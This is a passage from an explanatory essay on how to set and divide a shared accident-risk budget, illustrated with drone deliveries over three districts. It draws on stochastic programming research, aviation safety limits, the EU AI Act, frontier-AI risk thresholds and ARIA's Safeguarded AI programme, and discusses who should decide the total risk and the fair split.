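|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No penalty | 20.49 | 6.27 | 11.90 |
| 10 | Penalty | 13.67 | 11.03 | 12.35 |
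| 50 | No penalty | 16.41 | 8.01 | 13.69 |
| 50 | Penalty | 13.77 | 13.77 | 13.77 |
| 100 | No penalty | 17.16 | 8.55 | 13.74 |
| 100 | Penalty | 13.79 | 13.79 | 13.79 |

With 100 scenarios, the penalty equalised the depots' risks and raised the average by only 0.4%. With 10 scenarios the increase was 3.8%. (Almen and Dentcheva print a total of 12.48 for that case, which includes the penalty itself, and 12.615 in their text, which appears to be a mistake. The averages in the table leave the penalty out, so that the two versions are comparable.)

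Equality probably did so little harm here because the five depots have the same unit costs and can help one another, so a unit of stock does nearly as much good in one place as in the next. By contrast, District A is eight times as expensive to protect as District B, and equal shares there cost 8.8% more. A small change in the average can also hide a large individual loss. With 100 scenarios, the safest depot's risk rose by 61%, from 8.55 to 13.79, and the people who depend on it might not consider that fair.

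The method also lets each depot keep most of its data private, because each solves its own part of the problem and shares only limited information. It took up to three hours with 100 scenarios, which is acceptable for stocking depots in advance but too slow for steering a car.

### Choosing the reliability of each place

*Chance-Constrained Stochastic Programming under Variable Reliability Levels* (Elçi, Noyan and Bülbül, 2018) comes closer to a divided risk budget. It models relief planning with data from the 2011 earthquake in Van, Turkey. The planner decides where to open distribution points and how much to send to each of up to 94 settlements before it knows their needs. Supply must meet demand in settlement k with probability at least 1 − ε_k, and the planner also chooses ε_k. A common ceiling on ε_k gives every settlement the same minimum protection. The ceiling is usually 30% in the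 computational tests.

The planner can also give some places priority. A constraint such as 2ε_1 ≤ ε_2 limits the permitted chance of a shortage in the first settlement to half that in the second. This would suit district C if it contained the hospital.

Elçi and colleagues object to an earlier model's fixed penalty for each percentage point of risk. Reducing the chance of a shortage from 10% to 9% might take 50 extra units of supplies, while going from 5% to 4% might take 200. Their planner instead penalizes the expected size of the shortages beyond the chosen level, as a proportion of demand. Two settlements with the same chance of a shortage can then receive different penalties if one would lack a few boxes and the other nearly everything it needs.

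They also show how to add a shared budget, ε_1 + … + ε_m ≤ Γ. By Boole's inequality, all settlements then get enough with probability at least 1 − Γ. This guarantee is very demanding when there are many settlements, so they suggest that a Γ of 1 or more may be preferable in practice, while accepting that this gives up the joint guarantee. In tests on a related transport problem with 100 customers, they set Γ to 3, which allows an average shortage risk of 3% per customer. If shortages were independent and every customer had exactly that risk, the chance that nobody went short would be about 5%.

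Setting Γ to 3 may be sensible for relief supplies, since a shortage in one settlement is bad but doesn't make the whole operation a failure. It would make no sense for a city that had promised its residents a 1% limit. With Γ at 3, the budget still forces a trade-off between places, but it no longer usefully limits the chance that somebody is harmed.

Elçi and colleagues find that the results are sensitive to both the ceiling and the penalty for shortages, and suggest that decision makers who are unsure of these values compare the outcomes under several. Computing time is less of an obstacle. On the transport problems, their planner found the best solution in under 10 seconds on average, while the earlier method could not prove any solution best within an hour.

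### A test that would compare the splits

None of these experiments fixed the joint probability of an accident, divided it under several rules, and measured both the cost and who gets hurt. The multi-robot tests did fix a total, but it was the total of a learned score rather than an accident probability.

The operator could easily run such a test for the three districts by simulating 100,000 months under each split and counting the accidents. If the operator used every share in full, there should be about 800 accidents in A under the cheapest split and 333 under equal shares. The random error on a count of 333 is about 18, so the difference would be easy to see. The simulator would have to be independent of the company's planning model, because a shared mistake about the gusts over A would affect both the plan and the test.

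## Who should set the total and the split

Sharing a risk budget takes three separate decisions, and different people could make each of them.

| Decision | In the drone example | What it mainly requires |
|---|---|---|
| The total, Δ | At most 1% a month | A judgement about how much danger the deliveries are worth |
| The rule for the split | The cheapest split with no district above 0.5% | A judgement about what is fair between the districts |
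| The shares | 0.5% for A, 0.25% each for B and C | Maps, weather forecasts and costs |

Only the shares are mostly a technical matter, but whoever chooses the total and the rule still needs some facts about costs. For example, a city choosing between caps of 0.5% and 0.4% should know that the stricter cap adds 1.4 to the operator's costs.

### What the operator can claim

In Ono and Williams' work, the user of the planner sets Δ and the algorithm divides it into shares. The rule for the split follows from the cost function, so an engineer chooses it, perhaps without noticing, when specifying what the planner should minimise.

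This is reasonable for the small passenger aircraft, because the people who state the limit are the ones on board. A drone company is also the "user" of its planner, but it does not have the same standing to set the limit, because most of the risk falls on residents. The company's knowledge of routes, costs and weather is a good reason to let it calculate the shares, but not to let it choose the total.

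If the company expects each accident to cost it 500 in damages and lost business, it would prefer a total risk of 2% under the example's cost formula. If competition for faster deliveries doubled the cost of every precaution, it would prefer 4%, even though an accident would be just as bad for residents.

Something similar may have happened in AI. Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, point to Google's announcement that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it was willing to accept. They describe the motive as purely commercial, to avoid losing out to OpenAI. They concede that Google may have been too cautious before, so they object mainly to its reason for the change.

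### A regulator's total, divided by a hundred

Aviation has divided a risk budget for decades. *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, an older piece of European guidance on aircraft systems, sets a total for new designs, whose systems should cause a serious accident at most once in ten million flight hours. Checking a design against that figure would require analysing all its systems together, so the guidance assumes "arbitrarily" (its word) that an aircraft has about 100 possible failure conditions that would prevent it from flying on and landing safely. It gives each an equal share of the total, or one in a billion per flight hour.

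This is Boole's inequality with equal shares, so separate teams can analyse the brakes and the flight controls. But the total holds only if the assumed number of conditions is about right. An aircraft with 300 such conditions, each exactly at its limit, could have three serious accidents in ten million hours. An aircraft with 20 conditions would be held to one accident in 50 million hours.

The United States has used the same figure. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a limit of one in a billion per flight hour from 1988 guidance by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA replaced that guidance with *System Design and Analysis* (2024). The new document describes one acceptable way for a manufacturer to show that it meets the regulation, but it has no legal force of its own and allows other methods. The regulator therefore decides what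 counts as safe enough, while the manufacturer does the calculations and can argue for a different method.

Aviation's equal shares provide little evidence about fairness between people, because everyone on board is exposed to all 100 conditions. The FAA also asks manufacturers to consider risks to ground crew working next to the aircraft, but people who live under a flight path are in a different position. The risk to them may matter more in future, because the European regulator plans to apply the one-in-a-billion limit to electric air taxis that carry passengers over congested areas, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. A limit per flight hour doesn't cap the risk to any one neighbourhood, because that risk also depends on the number of flights. At a rate of one serious accident per ten million hours, a district with 100,000 flight hours overhead each month would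 have about a 1% chance of a serious accident each month.

Regulators can also set a total without controlling the split. Koessler and colleagues report that the US once had separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch: explosive debris, toxic gas and the pressure wave from a blast. Each limit was 30 in a million. To simplify licensing, the regulator replaced them with one combined limit of 100 in a million. The total permitted risk rose only from 90 to 100 in a million, but the permitted risk from toxic gas alone more than tripled. If the gas would reach different people than the debris, the new rule also lets a launch company move risk from one group to another.

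Regulators' risk limits often have weak foundations. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators appear to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically compared costs and benefits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the frequency they accept ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year. It would be hard to defend that whole range as expert knowledge. A better argument for letting a regulator set the limit is that the law gives it authority over the operator, and that courts and elected politicians can correct it.

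### Developers under European supervision

The EU's AI Act puts the first judgement on the developer of a system. Article 9(5) covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that affect people's access to jobs or education. The final wording, which Koessler and colleagues quote, requires the developer's safety measures to bring both the relevant remaining risk from each hazard and the overall remaining risk to a level that "is judged to be acceptable". Like a risk budget with caps, this limits both the parts and the whole, but the parts are hazards rather than people. The requirement also contains no number and doesn't specify who judges what is acceptable.

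The drafts of the EU AI Act differed on how to judge whether a risk was acceptable. The European Commission wanted developers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino consider this unworkable, because a developer can always add one more precaution. They report that when the Commission insisted on the same standard for medical devices, with no allowance for cost, some consultants told manufacturers to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. The European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged" acceptable, which would have made the trade-off with cost explicit. The final Act omits "reasonably" from that clause.

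Fraser and Bello y Villarino also suggest a British standard, under which risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator may skip a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. In the drone example, suppose the city values avoiding an accident at 500 and treats ten times that as grossly disproportionate. The operator would have to keep adding precautions until avoiding one more accident cost 5,000, which happens at a total risk of 0.2%. Choosing the value and the ratio therefore sets Δ.

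For general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risks, the Act requires risk management to be proportionate and to take account of how severe and probable the risks are. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, note that the EU's 2025 code of practice calls on developers who sign it to model those risks. The company that wants to release a model therefore also estimates its danger.

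Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed threshold gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy they suggest is to split a risk into steps and give each step to a different assessor. For a biological attack, one person might estimate the chance that someone acquires a weapon and another the chance that they release it. This makes it harder for one person to manipulate the result, but small biases can still compound. If five assessors each lower their figure by 20%, the final estimate is about a third of what it should be.

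### What expertise can settle

Koessler and colleagues, Fraser and Bello y Villarino, and Touzet and colleagues all think engineers should not decide alone how much risk is acceptable. Touzet and colleagues leave that decision to policymakers and democratic deliberation. The three groups disagree more about how much the decision should depend on the numbers.

Touzet and colleagues sketch a system in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with a preset limit. Setting the limit in advance prevents a company from deciding after the test that whatever result it got is acceptable. But Koessler and colleagues think risk estimates for the most advanced AI are still too unreliable to determine whether a system meets such a limit. There have been few incidents to learn from, and nobody can list everything a general-purpose system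 might do. They would use risk thresholds to inform decisions, mainly to help companies choose *capability thresholds*, which are abilities that trigger extra safety measures when a model acquires them. For example, a company might require stronger security once a model can give useful help with making a biological weapon.

The case for a binding number is stronger for delivery drones, which make many similar flights and fail in ways that engineers can count. But even a mature industry may refuse to rely on probabilities. Touzet and colleagues write that the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight bases certification on tests and measurements, and excludes estimated probabilities because nobody can verify them.

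Fraser and Bello y Villarino are more worried about who decides what the law leaves vague. Under the Act, standards bodies would largely decide this, and their members mostly come from the technology industry and have little experience with human rights. Fraser and Bello y Villarino want regulators to give more guidance and affected groups to have a say. This would make the choice of a limit more legitimate, but it wouldn't make the risk estimates more accurate.

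Scientists have not settled on limits either. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, lists practical thresholds for unacceptable risk among the research still needed on biological and chemical weapons. It describes itself as a scientific consensus, not a policy document.

### Letting the districts vote

Could the three districts simply vote? That works much better for some of the decisions than for others.

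Suppose the districts vote on the shares, starting from equal thirds of 1%, and each wants as little risk as possible. B and C can outvote A and give A 0.8% and themselves 0.1% each. A can then win B over by proposing 0.45% for A, 0.05% for B and 0.5% for C, which is much worse for C. Next, C can win A over by proposing 0.3% for A, 0.4% for B and 0.3% for C. The voting may never end, because no share can reach zero, so two districts can always gain by moving a little more risk onto the third.

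The total is a single number, so a vote on it can be more stable. If the districts prefer totals of 0.5%, 1% and 2%, and each likes a total less the further it is from its favourite, 1% beats every alternative in a majority vote. But the result depends on the split. Suppose each district would accept a risk of up to 0.3% for itself in return for the deliveries. With equal shares, all three would vote for a total of 0.9%. With the cheapest split, A would want a total of 0.375%, while B and C would both want 3%. B and C would outvote A, which would face a risk of 2.4%.

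A majority should not choose the total risk if a separate algorithm then puts most of it on a minority. A city could prevent this by capping each district's risk before choosing the total. It could also require a larger majority or let the districts bargain, although the outcome of bargaining depends on what each district would have without a deal.

### ARIA's search for better methods

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, has paid researchers to look for methods that go beyond a simple vote. It runs a £59 million programme on AI with quantitative safety guarantees. In October 2024, its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), offered £3.4 million to between two and six teams for up to 18 months. ARIA sought proposals on how representative groups could deliberate about acceptable risk thresholds, and on which bargaining solutions could help when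 stakeholders' risk tolerances can't be reconciled.

Another question in the call was how to find out a society's *risk curve*, a graph of how often it would accept accidents that kill at least a given number of people. A risk curve could improve on a single Δ because a city might accept a 1% monthly chance of a drone damaging a garage, but only a one-in-a-million chance of one causing a crash that kills ten people.

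*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's original thesis, describes three parts: tools for writing down and checking models of the world, machine learning to produce systems with guarantees, and real applications. Dalrymple moved the social research, including this work, from the machine-learning part to the tools because he saw it as something every application would need.

ARIA chose six teams. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a page that introduces them, gives these projects:

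- Markus Brill of the University of Warwick works on combining people's safety preferences.
- Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation works on deliberation about AI specifications.
- Joe Edelman and Ryan Lowe of the Meaning Alignment Institute work on better formal models of society.
- Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI works on AI that follows the law.
- Alex Petropoulos of the Centre for Future Generations works on how organisations that develop advanced AI should govern themselves.
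- Pascal Berrang and Mirco Giacobbe of the University of Birmingham, with Yang Zhang of the CISPA Helmholtz Center, work on verifying safety while protecting privacy.

Judging by their titles, Brill's and Ovadya's projects are the closest to dividing a shared risk budget. The page lists no publications or results. ARIA planned to choose the teams in February 2025, so the longest projects would finish around autumn 2026.

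The programme around them has changed. According to the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA moved away from the original machine-learning part in late 2025 and put more effort into the tools. It then shifted the applications towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. ARIA says AI had advanced faster than it expected, and that it had been wrong to think dangerous dual-use AI might not become openly available. It published a revised thesis in May 2026 and is now funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

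ARIA also says that contracts, funding and objectives for the tools part stay the same, which should include those of the six teams. However, the teams may have lost some of their best test cases. An electricity grid or a transport network would have been good for testing a method of dividing risk, because the places it serves can disagree about who should bear its failures. ARIA's existing projects on physical systems will run to their planned end, so some of this testing may still happen.

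### Asking everyone who is exposed

The most direct source of standing is the consent of the people at risk, which Koessler and colleagues include among the criteria that can make a risk acceptable. Consent works well when one person can refuse without stopping everyone else. For example, Jim Brennan's home in Michigan could go on a no-drones list because drones can fly around a single address, though they may then fly over his neighbours instead.

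A veto for everyone is much harder to accommodate. Every flight carries some risk, so no plan can satisfy a resident who refuses all risk. If each of 10,000 residents had a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a plan, independently of the others, the chance that they would all agree is about one in 22,000. The last household to sign could also demand a payment worth most of what the others would gain from the deal, even if it didn't mind the drones. A single refusal would block deliveries of urgent medicines as well as everyday goods such as shampoo.

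A more limited veto avoids most of this. The city could set an ordinary cap of, say, 0.5% and require a district's consent for anything above it. District A could then refuse to take 0.8%, or agree to it in return for a payment, but couldn't ground the whole fleet. However, a majority in A might accept the extra risk in return for cheaper deliveries when it falls mainly on the few streets directly under the flight path, so those streets may need a cap of their own.

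### Public limits, with an optimiser for the rest

One plausible arrangement is for a public body to set the total and a cap for each district, and for the operator's software to find the cheapest split within those limits. The public body then makes only a few decisions, and the operator can still adjust its routes every day. The public body can also enforce the limits without knowing the operator's costs, so the operator can't get a larger share by exaggerating those costs.

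However, a cap meant to prevent extreme cases also effectively sets A's share, because the optimiser gives A as much risk as the rules allow. The public body should choose a cap of 0.5% only if it would accept A bearing that much risk.

The effect of a fixed cap also depends on how many districts a city has. With 20 districts, a cap of 0.5% would let two of them carry almost the whole budget. A cap set at one and a half times the equal share would adjust to the number of districts, from 0.5% with three to 0.075% with 20. At least 14 of the 20 districts would then have to share the risk if the operator used the full budget.

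Having several operators creates another problem, because their risks add up. If three companies each have a budget of 1% and a cap of 0.5% in district A, its residents could face a risk of 1.5%. Each district's limit therefore has to cover all the companies together, and the public body also has to divide that limit among companies that will each want a larger share.

The public body may also want some rules that the optimiser can't trade against cost. Touzet and colleagues note that every safety-critical industry they reviewed has such rules. For instance, an airliner must be able to climb after an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off, however unlikely that is. A similar rule might require a delivery drone to land safely after losing one propeller, wherever it is flying. Touzet and colleagues also argue that the probability of the most severe AI risks must be zero. Testing selected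 scenarios can't show that the probability is zero, since it leaves out anything nobody thought of, and they acknowledge that a complete list of scenarios is impossible for advanced AI.

Finally, the limits may leave no workable plan. The public body should decide beforehand what happens in that case, because the operator will be under pressure to fly anyway. Flights carrying shampoo should be cancelled. For urgent medicine, a doctor or an emergency service might be allowed to approve an exception, and the city should record it and count its risk towards the budget.

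### Showing people their share

Residents can't object to a share they don't know about. The Commission's draft of the AI Act required developers to tell the "user" about the remaining risks, but the user of a drone system is the delivery company. So the city would have to publish each district's cap, its current share, the estimated risk and the accidents so far. It should also publish the cost of lowering each share, or the trade-off could end up in a separate document, as it did with medical devices.

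Outsiders must also be able to check the estimates. Dalrymple proposes that teams of people audit the mathematical models behind a safety guarantee, which requires the models to be written in a language people can read. A company that wants to keep its routes or software secret could give an independent auditor full access and publish only the results, although residents would then have to trust the auditor.

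### Appeals that move risk to others

A's residents might appeal because they think the estimate is wrong, the operator broke the rule, or the rule is unfair. An engineer can help with the estimate, and a court or regulator can check whether the operator followed the rule. A complaint that the rule is unfair should go to the public body that made it, or to the voters.

If district A wins an appeal, B and C may face more risk. For example, if A's cap fell from 0.5% to 0.4%, the optimiser would raise the caps for B and C from 0.25% to 0.3% each, so both districts should have a chance to be heard. Alternatively, the city could cancel the freed risk and leave the caps for B and C unchanged. The total would fall to 0.9%, and the operator would pay only about 0.4 more than if it could move the risk elsewhere. That seems a small cost for protecting districts that had no part in the dispute, at least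 until the next regular review.

### When the estimates change

Suppose new wind measurements show that drones are twice as likely to come down in A as the company thought. A's risk under the current plan is then 1%, not 0.5%, and the total could be as high as 1.5%. Meeting the limits again would add 5.5 to the company's costs, so it would probably ask the city to raise the limits. The city can discourage this by stating in advance that the company must pay for its own errors. Since accidents are too rare to reveal such an error quickly, the city should also collect data on near misses and minor harm, as Koessler and colleagues recommend for AI.

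A city also needs a rule for when precautions become cheaper. If better technology halved the cost of every precaution, a fixed limit of 1% would leave residents with the same risk. Under the cheapest split, the operator's cost would fall from 52.4 to 26.2, and the operator would keep the whole gain. If the city instead kept the price of risk at 1,000, the total risk would fall to 0.5% and the operator's cost to 29.7, so both sides would benefit. A city could therefore review Δ every few years and tighten it when safety becomes cheaper.

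### People who can't take part

Some of the people at risk, including children, hospital patients, visitors and people who will move to the district later, will never attend a meeting or vote. Others could take part in theory but lack the time or money. Fraser and Bello y Villarino cite similar barriers for civil society groups that want to influence technical standards, including rules that exclude them and a lack of funding. They also mention proposals to pay for these groups' participation.

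A public body can also protect people without waiting for them to speak. Koessler and colleagues report that US oil and gas facilities have to meet stricter risk limits near places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. In the drone example, a stricter cap for the hospital in C would protect patients who are too ill to answer a survey. But someone has to decide which groups qualify, and groups with good lawyers may qualify more easily than groups that need the protection more.

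The problem is larger for advanced AI, because the companies offer their services worldwide and the harm could occur almost anywhere. A national regulator may be the most legitimate body available for its own citizens, but people abroad can't vote out the government that oversees it. A partial remedy is to apply the same limits on individual risk to people abroad, so that a company can't satisfy its home regulator by moving the risk to another country.
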